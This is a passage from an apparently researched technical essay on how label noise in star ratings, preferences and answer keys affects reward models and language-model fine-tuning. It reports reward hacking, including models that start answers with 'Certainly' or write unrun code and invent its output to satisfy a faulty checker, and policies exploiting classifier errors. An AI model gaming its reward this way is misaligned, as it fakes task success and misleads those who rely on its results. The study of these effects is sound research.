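Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, added errors directly to the preference labels. A smaller model wrote pairs of summaries or chat replies, and a model with 11 billion parameters picked the better text in each pair. The team treated these picks as the gold standard and reversed between 5% and 50% of them. They then trained the smaller model on the altered labels with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred text relative to the other. They measured how often the larger model preferred the trained model's text to the starting model's.

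When fewer than 30% of preferences were flipped, each additional ten percentage points of flips lowered this win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. The trained model still won more than half the time with 45% of preferences flipped, but less than half with 50%.

The noisy-label formula may explain why the loss accelerates. If a share f of the preferences is wrong, the remaining signal is 1 − 2f. Raising f from 10% to 20% cuts the signal by a quarter, from 0.8 to 0.6, while raising it from 40% to 45% cuts the signal by half, from 0.2 to 0.1.

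A stronger KL penalty generally didn't help and sometimes made the results worse. That makes sense if the flips mainly weakened the push towards better text, because a stronger penalty weakens that push further.

The team tried flipping preferences at random with equal probability, flipping them more often when two texts were similar in quality, and taking preferences from a noisy copy of the gold score. All three did similar harm at the same error rate, and the team concluded that the rate mattered more than the type of error. But none of the three favoured a particular phrase or style, so the policy had no consistent mistake to exploit, and the experiment doesn't show that systematic errors would be equally mild.

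Another experiment, in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), flipped some of the labels recording which of two chatbot replies people preferred. A DPO model's accuracy at picking the preferred reply fell from 63.6% with no added flips to 55.2% with 40% of the labels flipped. Guessing would score 50%, so the model lost about three-fifths of its advantage over chance.

### Random and systematic errors in checked answers

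In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks each answer, for example against an answer key, and gives it a reward of 1 or 0. Researchers can know which answers are correct, so they can add errors to the reward and measure the effect precisely.

If the checker wrongly rejects a share μ of good answers and wrongly accepts a share ν of bad ones, the average rewards for good and bad answers differ by

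J = 1 − μ − ν

which is the same factor as in the noisy-label formula. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived what happens if the errors are random. When J is above 0, the policy learns more slowly but eventually reaches the same accuracy as with correct rewards. At J = 0.5, it needs roughly twice as many training steps. At J = 0, it learns nothing, and below 0 it gets worse. Their experiments, which trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python programs, showed the predicted change of direction at J = 0.

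Real training is limited, however. According to Gupta and Joshi, at J = 0.3 the model scored 16.0 when most errors were wrong rejections and 14.6 when most were wrong acceptances, compared with 20.8 for correct rewards. With a KL penalty, even unlimited training wouldn't necessarily close the gap, because multiplying the reward differences by J changes the ideal policy in the same way as raising the penalty from β to β/J.

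In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random and systematic errors by training models to add and subtract decimal numbers. The models started at about 20% accuracy and reached about 90% with a correct checker. When the checker randomly rejected half of the correct answers or accepted a fifth of the wrong ones, the models learned more slowly, but the final result changed little.

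Systematic rejection of correct answers also mostly delayed learning. In the most extreme test, the checker rejected every answer in English, so nearly all correct answers failed at first. One model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic.

Systematic acceptances were more harmful. When the checker accepted any answer containing "Certainly", the model learned to begin with that word. Its reasoning remained mostly correct, but the model stopped improving because it was already getting nearly full reward. When the checker accepted any answer containing "python", the model learned to write code that nobody ran and then make up the result. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy ended at 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python", compared with 85.6% with correct rewards.

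Egashira and colleagues explained the difference by how often a pattern appears at the start of training and whether texts with it tend to be better or worse than average. Common patterns that accompanied bad answers caused collapse. Rare ones usually faded, because the policy seldom wrote them and learned from the other rewards to avoid them. The formula for the ideal policy doesn't include this effect because it gives the result of perfect optimisation. A real policy may never write an overrated text often enough to learn that it earns a high reward.

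The initial error rate poorly predicted how much the errors harmed the model. In another test, the checker accepted answers that were close to the correct number. Accepting only near misses that were too high, or only those that were too low, produced fewer errors at the start than accepting both. But it led to a worse final result, probably because it consistently pushed the model to overestimate or underestimate.

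### Tolerance and damage from wrong answer keys

Earlier studies had reported that models could learn mathematics from very noisy rewards. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, re-examined one dataset whose answer keys, taken from a model's own mistakes, were all supposed to be wrong. They checked 20 by hand and found that 8 were correct, often because a problem had several valid answers or the same answer could be written in another form. They then used language models and further manual checks to remove 16.4% of the dataset, leaving 12,769 problems with wrong keys.

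A model trained on the cleaned set of wrong keys scored 9.0 percentage points lower on MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics problems, than one trained on correct keys. It scored 10.0 and 8.5 points lower on two groups of competition problems. Training with the wrong keys worked no better than rewarding the model only for putting its answer in a box. Scores fell by an average of 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

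The researchers also tested the effect of mistakes people had made when writing database queries. They took 600 training questions and corrected the answers to 372 of them, or 62%. Five models were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate when trained on the original answers than when trained on the corrected ones. This is evidence about natural errors, but 62% is far above the error rates estimated for two-class star labels.

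Gupta and Joshi summarise the strongest contrary result, from Lv and colleagues, who reversed the rewards on 40% of questions. Their model still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, slightly below the 75.9% it reached with correct rewards. Differences between the errors in these studies explain much of the disagreement.

| Error in the reward | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewards reversed on a random 40% of questions (Lv and colleagues) | 72.0% instead of 75.9% |
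| The model's own mistakes as the key for 10% of questions (Zhu and Kang) | 1.5 points lower |
| The same for all questions (Zhu and Kang) | 9.8 points lower |
| Any answer with "Certainly" accepted (Egashira and colleagues) | 64.3% instead of 85.6% |
| Any answer with "python" accepted (Egashira and colleagues) | 0.6% instead of 85.6% |

When Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on a question, every wrong answer earned a reward, so training didn't favor any one mistake. A wrong answer key rewards one specific mistake, and Zhu and Kang's keys rewarded mistakes the model already tended to make. Their model earned 149% more reward from the wrong keys than from correct ones. But no single trick worked on every question, which may be why its accuracy declined gradually instead of collapsing as it did with "python".

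Some of the apparent tolerance of reward errors may have little to do with learning from the reward. A model that climbs from 4.8% to 72.0% may partly be learning to present answers it could already work out. Gupta and Joshi also describe an experiment in which random rewards improved one model's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Other model families improved little or got worse. The model that improved could complete many MATH-500 problems from their opening words, so it had probably seen them before. As with eBay's randomly selected translations, an improvement after training doesn't prove that the feedback was useful.

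Tolerance of reward error also varies between models. A Llama model collapsed when Lv and colleagues reversed 30% of rewards, even though J was still 0.4, a value at which the theory predicts only slower learning. In the survey, 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used Qwen models, so results that look general may partly reflect how those models behave.

### From answer keys to star ratings

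These percentages come from mathematics problems and preference pairs, so none of them predicts how much harm a reward trained on reviews would do. A program can check a sum, but the warmth of a reply has no answer key. Preference pairs have only one error rate because swapping the two texts reverses the correct label, as *ROPO* (2024) explains. Star labels have two error rates, which differ widely in the rough estimates for hotels and apps.

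The formula for the ideal policy applies to any reward, and it suggests that some of those errors matter less for generating text than for classifying it. A classifier trained on the earlier kettle reviews would label the complaint about the late parcel positive. A reward model would still score plain praise higher, so a policy that could write anything would produce praise. The error matters more when the prompt rules out plain praise, for instance by asking for a critical review. The reward model would then score the complaint about the parcel above the milder one about the sticking lid.

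Correcting the star labels wouldn't fix the inflated reward in the chatbot example. "Great product, highly recommend!" is correctly labelled positive, but its reward is too high because the developer wanted warmth and the labels measured approval of a product. Strong optimisation would still push the policy towards the sentences that most reliably come with five stars, and comparing those sentences with their ratings would reveal no mismatch.

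## Text generated from sentiment rewards trained on reviews

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI trained a language model to continue passages of fiction in a positive tone. One version learned from Amazon star ratings and another from readers' choices among continuations, and readers then compared the two. No other published experiment seems to test a reward learned from star ratings so directly.

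### A reward from stars and a reward from readers

The team started with a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 that it had fine-tuned on BookCorpus, a collection of books. The model received a short excerpt and continued it for up to 24 tokens (words or pieces of words).

To build the reward based on star ratings, the team trained a small classifier on Amazon reviews, sorted by rating into two classes of equal size. The reward for a text was the classifier's log odds that the text was a positive review.

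The team built this reward as a cheap substitute for human judgement while testing their training method, and they did not claim that it suited fiction.

For the other reward, paid workers read an excerpt with four continuations and chose the most "positive and happy" one. Their instructions told them to consider the moods of the characters and the narrator, and to treat sexually explicit or offensive text as strongly negative. The team fitted a reward model to 5,000 of these choices. Below, "review-trained policy" means the policy trained with the reward based on stars, and "reader-trained policy" means the one trained with the reward based on workers' choices.

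To compare two policies, the team generated two continuations with each policy for each of 1,024 new excerpts. Three workers then chose the best of the four continuations by majority vote.

| The reader-trained policy against | Preferred | Not preferred |
|---|---|---|
| the starting model | 88% | 12% |
| the review-trained policy | 77% | 23% |
| a policy trained on 20,000 choices | 48% | 52% |

With 1,024 excerpts, the 77% has a standard error of only about 1.3 points. But the team gave no error bars because they couldn't estimate the variation between training runs, which they thought was the largest source of error.

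Their table doesn't compare the review-trained policy with the starting model, but we can guess the result from the other figures. The reader-trained policy has odds of 0.88/0.12 ≈ 7.3 against the starting model and 0.77/0.23 ≈ 3.3 against the review-trained policy. If each policy has a fixed strength, and the odds of one beating another are the ratio of their strengths, the review-trained policy would have odds of about 7.3/3.3 ≈ 2.2 against the starting model and would win about 69% of the time. So the star-derived reward probably made the text happier, but much less so than the readers' reward.

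### Why readers preferred the other policy

Some of the Amazon ratings will not have matched the sentiment of their reviews. The classifier was also trained on product reviews but used to score fiction, and the stars recorded approval of a product, whereas the workers looked for happiness in the text. The 77% figure can't separate the effects of these three factors.

The paper's appendix prints nine random continuations from each policy, and several from the review-trained policy sound like customer reviews. In a scene with a man called Gunnar, the policy wrote, "I love this. I love this whole room. I'm going to enjoy it." After a passage about a local politician, one continuation ends, "I love that story. You should read it again." By a rough count, four of the nine express approval or make a recommendation like this. Three are cheerful in a way that suits the scene, and two aren't positive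 at all, including one in which a boy at a police station reports a kidnapping.

Seven of the reader-trained policy's nine continuations mention a smile, compared with two from the review-trained policy and none from the starting model. In its continuation at the same police station, the constable waves the visitors in, "his eyes twinkling". The smiling is repetitive, but it follows the instruction to consider the characters' moods.

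Wrong star ratings don't explain these samples well. "I love this" and the invented product praise really are positive, so correcting the labels wouldn't stop the policy from writing them. Errors spread evenly over the reviews would mostly have weakened the reward, and the team often adjusted β automatically to reach a chosen KL, which would have offset much of that weakening. Errors concentrated in certain kinds of reviews may still have done some harm that nine samples are too few to reveal.

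The samples fit the other two explanations better, but don't distinguish between them. A reward that had learned the language of approval would favour "I love this whole room", and so would one trained only on product reviews. The kidnapping looks more like a problem with unfamiliar text, since a classifier has little chance to learn from Amazon reviews that kidnappings are bad. But the starting model could have written that sentence even without the reward.

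Another possibility is that the team optimised one policy harder than the other. They set the reader-trained policy's KL to 10 nats (KL measured with natural logarithms), so the policy gives its own texts, on a geometric average, about e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000 times the probability that the starting model gave them. For a smaller model with 124 million parameters, trained on the star-derived reward, they report a target of 8 nats, or a factor of about 3,000. They don't report the KL of the review-trained policy in the 77% comparison. If it was above 10 nats, the policy's odd phrases might come from over-optimisation, and a less optimised version might have done better. The policy might instead have needed more training if its KL was lower.

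When the team trained without a KL penalty, the policy gave every excerpt the same continuation, beginning "!! These These These sound flowed instantly". The classifier gave this a 99.97% probability of being positive. Hardly any customers can have written such a review, so wrong ratings are unlikely to have caused the high score. The classifier was extrapolating to text unlike its training data.

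The comparison also favoured the reader-trained policy in two ways unrelated to star ratings. Its reward model started from the full 36-layer GPT-2, while the review classifier had only 6 layers. The workers who judged the results also came from the same company as those who made the training choices. Ziegler and colleagues warned that such a test shows a policy has learned to produce text these workers prefer, which may not be what the researchers care about. The workers often disagreed about which text was best, with pairs of them picking the same continuation out of four only 38% of the time, compared with 25% for random choices.

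### Star ratings as control codes

Star ratings can also steer generated text without a reward. In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained a model with 1.63 billion parameters on 140 gigabytes of text, which they marked with codes for its source and other features. The code for Amazon reviews was "Reviews", and a rating could follow it. A user who enters "Reviews Rating: 5.0" gets new text like the text that followed this code in training, such as praise for a hair product. One sample generated with "Rating: 1.0" contained the complaint "a complete waste of money".

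When a model is trained to generate reviews from a given star rating, the reviewers' own stars are the only sentiment labels, and no classifier scores the output. The model learns the probability of each text given the rating. If 3% of five-star reviews in the training data are complaints, an ideal model writes a complaint about 3% of the time when a user asks for five stars. It therefore reproduces the error rate in the labels, whereas strong optimisation against a reward can multiply that rate.

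Rating codes work much worse outside reviews. For *GeDi* (2020), readers scored continuations of 50 book openings for positivity from 1 to 5 and noted whether each text resembled an Amazon review or a film review.

| Model | Positivity when asked for positive text | Positivity when asked for negative text | Resembled a review |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTRL, with Amazon ratings | 2.86 | 2.90 | 29–32% Amazon |
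| Model trained on labelled IMDb reviews, writing by itself | 3.36 | 2.15 | 61–65% film |
| GPT-2 XL, guided by that IMDb model | 3.65 | 1.98 | 2–7% film |

GPT-2 XL without guidance scored 3.18. Prompting CTRL for five stars or one star made almost no difference to the tone of its continuations, and nearly a third of them turned into Amazon reviews.

In the guided version, GPT-2 XL proposes each next word, and the IMDb model compares how likely the word would be in a positive and in a negative review. "Wonderful" is more likely in a positive review, so guidance raises its probability. A word such as "film" is about equally likely in both, so guidance changes its probability little. This probably explains why the guided text stayed close to fiction.

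The last two rows of the table rely on the same star-derived labels, so label errors can't explain why guidance worked better. A model trained on the IMDb labels learned enough about tone to change how readers judged fiction, despite any errors in those labels. CTRL's failure was therefore probably due more to the move away from reviews than to wrong stars. However, the test was small, with two readers scoring each text, and CTRL's ratings came from a different site.

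Ziegler and colleagues' review classifier also guided a model that already generated fiction. The result for the guided text supports the guess that their review-trained policy produced happier text than the starting model, but it doesn't explain why readers liked the other policy's text so much more.

### How to separate the causes

To change one thing at a time, a team could train four reward models of the same size on the same number of texts, use each to train several policies, and compare the policies at the same KL divergence. Readers would then choose the happier continuation of each piece of fiction without knowing which policy wrote which.

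| Training texts | Labels | What changes from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | the reviewers' stars | – |
| The same reviews | readers' judgements of whether the text approves of the product | star-label errors |
| The same reviews | readers' judgements of how happy the text sounds | approval becomes happiness |
| Passages of fiction | readers' judgements of how happy the text sounds | reviews become fiction |

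If policies from the top two rows did equally well, incorrect star ratings would have done no measurable harm. A large improvement in the last row would suggest that the difference between reviews and fiction mattered. The order of the changes could affect the results because few product reviews describe anyone's happiness. A thorough team would therefore also have readers label fiction for approval.

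The effect of label errors might be small. If readers preferred the policy trained with corrected labels 52% of the time, a study would need about 4,900 excerpts for an 80% chance of detecting that preference, nearly five times as many as Ziegler and colleagues used. Differences between training runs would raise that number.

### When every label is wrong

While reorganising their code at OpenAI, Ziegler and colleagues accidentally flipped the sign of the reward. This alone would usually produce incoherent text, but the same mistake also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, so the policy stayed close to natural language. It learned to write fluent English that was as negative as possible.

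In the noisy-label formula, this corresponds to μ = ν = 1, so the chance of a positive label is 1 − η, and the log odds change sign. The ideal policy becomes

π(y | x) ∝ ρ(y | x) × exp(−r(x, y) / β)

The instructions told workers to rate sexually explicit text very low, but the policy soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the excerpt was innocent. The researchers were asleep during training, so they noticed the problem only after it had finished. They suggested letting any worker stop a training run that was going wrong.

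A reversed reward trained on Amazon stars would presumably have produced furious complaints, because those reviews have the lowest ratings. That fault would be easy to notice. If the reward only overrated a few kinds of sentence, a reader might need many samples of the policy's output to see a pattern.

### When one classifier sets the goal and measures success

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, a method for training a policy directly on preferences. In one test, the researchers trained policies to complete IMDb reviews positively. They fine-tuned GPT-2-large on IMDb reviews, gave it the opening words of a review and generated several completions. They then paired the completions and labelled as preferred whichever one a sentiment classifier rated more likely to be positive. After training, they measured each policy's success with the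 same classifier, which they called the "ground-truth reward function".

The classifier is SiEBERT, which was trained on 15 datasets. At least ten consist of reviews or review titles, including the IMDb collection and large sets from Amazon and Yelp, whose labels usually come from star ratings. The other datasets include tweets. SiEBERT matches 96.0% of the star-derived labels on held-out IMDb reviews. The model's documentation advises users to label some of their own texts by hand to check how well it works on them.

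The test is circular as a measure of sentiment because any classifier mistakes that a policy learns to exploit in training also raise its test score. The policy can therefore beat another whose texts readers would prefer. For much the same reason, the star-rated test set favoured the model that misclassified complaints about late parcels.

Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, showed how far a star-trained classifier can differ from readers. Their method, PPLM, steers GPT-2 with a small classifier while it writes. They trained that classifier on SST-5, which contains film-review sentences labelled by readers. Human readers and a separate classifier trained on IMDb star ratings then judged the texts.

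| Texts | Right sentiment, according to readers | Right sentiment, according to the IMDb classifier |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 without control | 19.3% | 52.2% |
| PPLM, best version | 73.7% | 78.8% |
| CTRL | 76.7% | 96.6% |
| GPT-2 trained on human feedback by Ziegler and colleagues | 13.3% | 77.8% |

The classifier rated CTRL far above PPLM, and the policy trained on human feedback about the same as PPLM. Readers found CTRL and PPLM similar and strongly preferred PPLM to the policy trained on human feedback. The readers compared texts in pairs and could answer "neither", so a mildly positive text could lose to a stronger one and still be classified as positive. The samples were also small, apparently 30 texts for CTRL and 45 for the policy trained on human feedback. But none of these models had been trained to score well on this particular classifier. A policy trained on the same classifier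 that evaluates it has more opportunity to exploit the classifier's mistakes.

The poor result for human feedback is also a reason not to blame stars for every failure. That policy had learned from readers' choices about fiction, but it still did poorly here, where it had to continue unfamiliar openings such as "The potato".

A good defence of the IMDb task is that it tests the optimiser, not the labels. Rafailov and colleagues wanted to know which training method earns the most reward for a given KL divergence, so they needed a reward they could calculate exactly, but it didn't have to match what readers think. DPO earned more of the classifier's reward at every KL than PPO, the usual reinforcement-learning method, even when PPO had direct access to the classifier. That result doesn't depend on the classifier judging every review correctly.

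The defence doesn't cover the claim in the paper's abstract that DPO is better at controlling the sentiment of generated text. That claim is about what the text expresses, and the team had no readers check it. Their human study covered only summaries of forum posts. They did choose a larger classifier as the scorer after finding the default one's rewards somewhat inaccurate.

Researchers still use the task. *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* (2024) describes its classifier more cautiously, as "a proxy for ground truth". *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025) uses SiEBERT to supply preference labels because the IMDb collection has no human ones. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) and *Direct Hidden-State Alignment* (2026) both repeat the 2023 set-up with the same classifier. In the latter, the classifier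 scores even empty completions, and the paper also reports how many completions were not empty, which would expose a policy that earned its reward with empty text.

Two other studies change the simulated reader. In *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025), one group of simulated users gives 70% weight to sentiment, as measured by another IMDb classifier, and 30% to brevity. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) adds random noise to a classifier's scores before choosing the better text, to imitate an inconsistent person. This doesn't test the effect of wrong star ratings, because the noise doesn't depend on the text's content and the original scores are still treated as correct.

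*Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) avoids the circularity by evaluating generated text without a star-trained classifier. It steers a model to rewrite negative IMDb reviews positively, then uses a language model to judge whether the new version sounds more positive and covers the same points, so the evaluation is still automated.

None of these designs isolates the effect of wrong star ratings, because they either treat a finished classifier as correct or don't use one. To isolate it, researchers would have to retrain the classifier on corrected labels and have readers compare the resulting texts. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to do both.

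## Checking and correcting star labels

Each remedy for bad star labels fixes only one kind of error. Dropping three-star reviews doesn't correct a complaint with a five-star rating, and even with perfect labels, the data would still lack the opinions of customers who never post reviews.

| Error | Remedy | What it needs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middling scores on unclear texts | Drop the middle scores | nothing extra | the model still meets such texts in use |
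| Authors use the scale differently | Calibrate each author's scores | several reviews per author | people who post once |
| Stars and text disagree | Have readers relabel a sample | readers' time | habits that all readers share |
| A few odd labels among many good ones | Confident learning | a classifier trained on the stars | errors that many reviewers share |
| Errors at a steady rate in each class | Correct the loss | μ and ν | rates that vary with the text |
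| Errors whose rate varies with the text | Estimate a rate for each text | a small set of clean labels | kinds of text missing from that set |
| Some customers rarely post | Reweight the reviews | posting rates | texts that nobody posts |

### Unclear middles and different scales

Dropping the middle scores takes little work, but it removes only some of the doubtful labels. Among the app reviews that Aralikatte and colleagues re-rated, about 15% of the remaining two-class labels didn't match readers' judgements. If the team also drops three-star reviews from the test set, it won't know how its classifier treats the lukewarm reviews that customers will keep writing. It is safer to drop three-star reviews from the training set only.

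Some authors give three stars where others would give four. The obvious correction, which compares each rating with the author's own average, made the labels worse on Dianping, perhaps because it penalised diners who choose good restaurants. A gentler version would compare each rating with what the text leads one to expect. The team trains a model f on everybody's reviews to predict the rating from the text, then estimates each author's habit as

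habit = n / (n + k) × average of (r − f(x))

where r is a rating, x its text and n the number of reviews by that author. The constant k controls how much evidence the correction requires. It is the variance of r − f(x) within one author's reviews, divided by the variance of habits between authors.

Suppose k is 4 and a diner's ratings average one star below the predictions. If she has written four reviews, the team estimates that she habitually rates half a star below the norm, so it adds half a star to each of her ratings. If she had written 40, it would add 0.9 stars. A diner who picks good restaurants also writes warm reviews, so his ratings match the predictions and the team leaves them unchanged.

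The method can do little to correct the stars of someone who has posted only once. It also can't tell a generous rater from an understated writer, since both give more stars than their words suggest. Lowering the stars is right for both if the label should describe the text, but wrong for the understated writer if the label should record her opinion. The Dianping rule also looked sensible, so a team should test any correction like this on texts that readers have labelled.

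### Asking readers, and whether to trust them

People who read the reviews can supply information that the stars don't contain. They should see the text without its rating, its author or the product's average score, and have the option to answer "mixed or unclear". Two people read each review, and a third settles disagreements. The team must draw the reviews at random, because a sample of suspicious ones can't show how common errors are in the whole collection.

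Reader labels are arguably a proxy too, since no reader can see what an author felt. The readers in Borgholt and colleagues' study also avoided the ends of the scale and often disagreed with one another.

People's tendency to avoid the ends of a rating scale matters little with two classes, but it does matter to researchers who want to measure intensity. They could ask which of two texts is more positive, as Pang and Lee did, since a comparison doesn't require anyone to choose an extreme rating.

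Readers disagree about sentiment partly through carelessness and partly because some texts are ambiguous. Averaging their labels reduces the effect of carelessness. If three of five careful readers call a text positive, a training label of 0.6 keeps the information about their disagreement that a majority label would lose.

Readers can't always tell from a text what its author felt, and adding more readers won't fix that. If the model is meant to predict authors' feelings, the team would have to ask authors, perhaps with a short question just after they post. If it is meant to predict the sentiment of the text, a careful reader's judgement of the words alone is the right target. Star ratings still record authors' verdicts, so the team should keep them alongside the new labels.

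### Relabelling with a language model

A language model can label 100,000 reviews in the time people need to label a few hundred. Replacing the stars is an improvement only if the model's labels match readers' judgments more often than the stars do.

With two classes, that standard is hard to meet. Star labels have the wrong polarity in roughly 1% to 7% of cases, so a model that matches readers 95% of the time might be no improvement. With three classes, the standard is much easier to meet. Stars differed from readers' labels on about 20% of app reviews, and a model that was 90% accurate would halve that rate.

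The 2025 and 2026 results described earlier don't show whether models meet these standards on reviews. The 2025 study of tweets scored language models against sentiment labels that may often have been wrong. Khan and Misri compared one model's labels with another's, but two models may share mistakes that no reader would make. The two people who labelled app reviews for *What Users Think of Generative AI* differed on 6.4% of them, so even a good model might differ from one reader about as often.

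A team can also use the model to make a small human sample go further. With "mismatch" for a text whose label differs from its stars,

mismatch rate = model's rate on all reviews + average of (readers' verdict − model's verdict) on the sample

where a verdict is 1 for a mismatch and 0 otherwise. The second term removes the model's average bias. If the stars are wrong on 5% of reviews and readers check 2,000 at random, their verdicts alone give a 95% margin of about ±1.0 percentage point. Adding a model that differs from the readers on 2% of texts narrows this to ±0.6. One that differs on 10% widens it to ±1.4, so the team would do better to ignore it.

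### Finding suspect labels

A team can search its own reviews for errors with confident learning, the method that Northcutt and colleagues used on the IMDb and Amazon collections. *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) sets out the full procedure. For each class, the method counts the reviews that reach that class's confidence threshold, then scales the counts up to the whole collection. In this invented collection of 10,000 reviews, about half reach a threshold and are counted.

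| Recorded label | Reviews | Clearly negative | Clearly positive | Negative, scaled up | Positive, scaled up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive | 9,000 | 100 | 4,900 | 180 | 8,820 |
| negative | 1,000 | 380 | 20 | 950 | 50 |

The estimate is 180 + 50 = 230 wrong labels, or 2.3%. Both noise rates also follow from the table. Of 1,130 truly negative texts, 180 have a positive label, so ν ≈ 16%. Of 8,870 truly positive texts, 50 have a negative label, so μ is about 0.6%. To decide which 230 reviews to remove, one version of the method ranks reviews by the classifier's confidence in the recorded label minus its confidence in the best alternative. The team then trains a new classifier on the remaining reviews, giving extra weight to classes that lost many.

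Northcutt and colleagues tried this on about ten million Amazon reviews with one, three or five stars. Many of the most suspect labels were obvious errors, such as one star for a review that called a product "very easy TO USE". One customer had written that he gave five stars "under duress" and would rather have given three. But the list also included sarcastic one-star reviews, such as "Just what the world needs, more generic r&b", which the classifier had misclassified as positive. Their labels were correct, and deleting such reviews removes the examples from which a better classifier could learn to recognize sarcasm.

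Training without the reviews that confident learning flagged as likely errors raised accuracy from 84.4% to about 90% in the longest runs with a million reviews. This gain overstates how much the method would help with ordinary reviews. Fewer than 4% of the original labels seemed to be wrong, too few to show much benefit, so the team filled about a quarter of the training set with reviews that the method had already flagged. The errors in the experiment were therefore ones it could find. The test labels were also stars, so the result doesn't show better agreement with readers.

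A full manual check of another dataset shows that confident learning can miss most of the wrong labels. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) reports wrong or uncertain labels on 11.8% of the 40,000 scanned document pages checked. Confident learning estimated 2.0% to 6.0%, depending on the classifier, and at its default settings it found less than a quarter of the wrong labels. Flagging every page where the classifier's prediction differed from the label found 23.5% to 38.4% of the wrong labels, but about half or more of those flags were false alarms. Document categories differ from sentiment, so the exact shortfall won't carry over to reviews, but an estimate from confident learning alone is best treated as a minimum.

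Automatically deleting flagged labels also removes good ones, since readers supported 45% of the IMDb labels that Northcutt and colleagues had flagged using confident learning. The method is more useful for choosing which reviews people should check next.

### Correcting the loss

A team that knows its labels' error rates can correct the training loss without correcting the labels. For a given text, let ℓ₁ be the loss if the label is positive and ℓ₀ the loss if it is negative. The team needs corrected losses, L₁ and L₀, that on average equal the loss under the correct label.

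A truly positive text keeps its label with probability 1 − μ, and a truly negative one gets the wrong label with probability ν. The corrected losses must therefore satisfy

(1 − μ)L₁ + μL₀ = ℓ₁

νL₁ + (1 − ν)L₀ = ℓ₀

Multiplying the first equation by 1 − ν and the second by μ, then subtracting, removes L₀. The factor left in front of L₁ is (1 − μ)(1 − ν) − μν, which simplifies to 1 − μ − ν. Eliminating L₁ in the same way gives the other loss, so

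L₁ = [(1 − ν)ℓ₁ − μℓ₀] / (1 − μ − ν)

L₀ = [(1 − μ)ℓ₀ − νℓ₁] / (1 − μ − ν)

The solution requires μ + ν < 1. Natarajan and colleagues proved that the average is correct for any bounded loss, and Pan and colleagues use the same formulas in CleanRM.

To check it, take the rough hotel estimates, μ = 0.01 and ν = 0.21, and a complaint that the classifier gives a 10% chance of being positive. With the usual logarithmic loss, ℓ₁ = −ln 0.1 ≈ 2.303 and ℓ₀ = −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.105. The formulas give L₁ ≈ 2.331 and L₀ ≈ −0.486. Over many such complaints, 21% have a positive label, so the average is

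0.21 × 2.331 + 0.79 × (−0.486) ≈ 0.105

which is the loss on the correct label. Without the correction, the average would be 0.567, and training would push the classifier to treat the complaint as more positive.

A negative loss lets the complaints with correct labels make up for those with wrong ones. The method also makes individual losses vary more. Natarajan and colleagues' error bound has a term proportional to 1/(1 − μ − ν), so the method needs far more data when the labels are very noisy.

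For a team that only wants two classes, they also offer a simpler remedy, which weights mistakes on the two recorded labels differently. In its simplest form, the team trains as usual and calls a text positive when the predicted chance of a positive label exceeds

(1 − μ + ν) / 2

For the hotel estimates, the cut-off is 0.60, but it will be wrong if the estimated rates are wrong. If ν were really 0.05, the right cut-off would be 0.52, and using 0.60 would classify mildly positive reviews as negative.

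### When the error rate depends on the text

When the error rates are the same for every text, we can estimate them from the labels of the plainest texts. If the plainest praise is labeled positive 99% of the time and the plainest complaints 21% of the time, then μ is about 0.01 and ν about 0.21 for every text. When the rates vary, we can't use plain texts to estimate the rates for a mixed review, and the review's own labels fit several explanations, as with the late-parcel complaint earlier. Each row below gives a 0.60 chance of a positive label.

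| True chance of positive, η | μ | ν |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 0.40 | 0 |

A million more star labels would make the estimate of 0.60 more precise, but they wouldn't show which row is correct. That requires an additional assumption or some clean labels.

CleanRM adds clean labels. Pan and colleagues designed it for reward models that learn from feedback on single replies, such as likes, which resemble two-class star labels more than paired comparisons do. It first trains an estimator that reads a text and outputs its own pair of rates, μ(x) and ν(x). With r = 1 for a positive label and 0 for a negative one, it then converts each noisy label to

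estimated true label = (r − ν(x)) / (1 − μ(x) − ν(x))

In the first row of the table, a positive label becomes 1 and a negative one becomes −1. If 60% of the labels are positive, the average is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, which is the true chance of positive sentiment. Individual values can fall outside 0 to 1, and only their average is meaningful.

The estimator learns its rates through optimal transport, a method of pairing two collections so that the total mismatch is as small as possible. Here the collections are texts with noisy labels and texts with clean ones. The mismatch of a pair is larger if the texts differ in meaning or if the estimated true label differs from the clean label. A five-star complaint about a late parcel would pair with clean complaints about late parcels, all marked negative, and the estimator could reduce the mismatch by raising ν for such texts. Finally, CleanRM trains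 the reward model with the corrected loss, using each text's own rates.

The proof that this recovers the true rates assumes that every text has clean examples of both classes close to it. If the clean set contains no delivery complaints, the estimator can't learn what star ratings reviewers give when they complain about delivery.

### What the 2026 experiments tested

Pan and colleagues tested CleanRM on three collections of scored chatbot replies. HelpSteer has helpfulness scores, UltraFeedback has overall scores from GPT-4, and PKU-SafeRLHF has ratings of how harmful a reply is. The researchers split each set of scores into two classes and treated those labels as correct. They set aside 5% of the training data as the clean set and flipped labels in the rest. The chance of a flip depended on how another model, trained on the clean labels, had scored the text.

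The table shows R², the share of variance in the clean test labels that each reward model explained. A negative value means the model predicted the labels less accurately than always predicting their average would.

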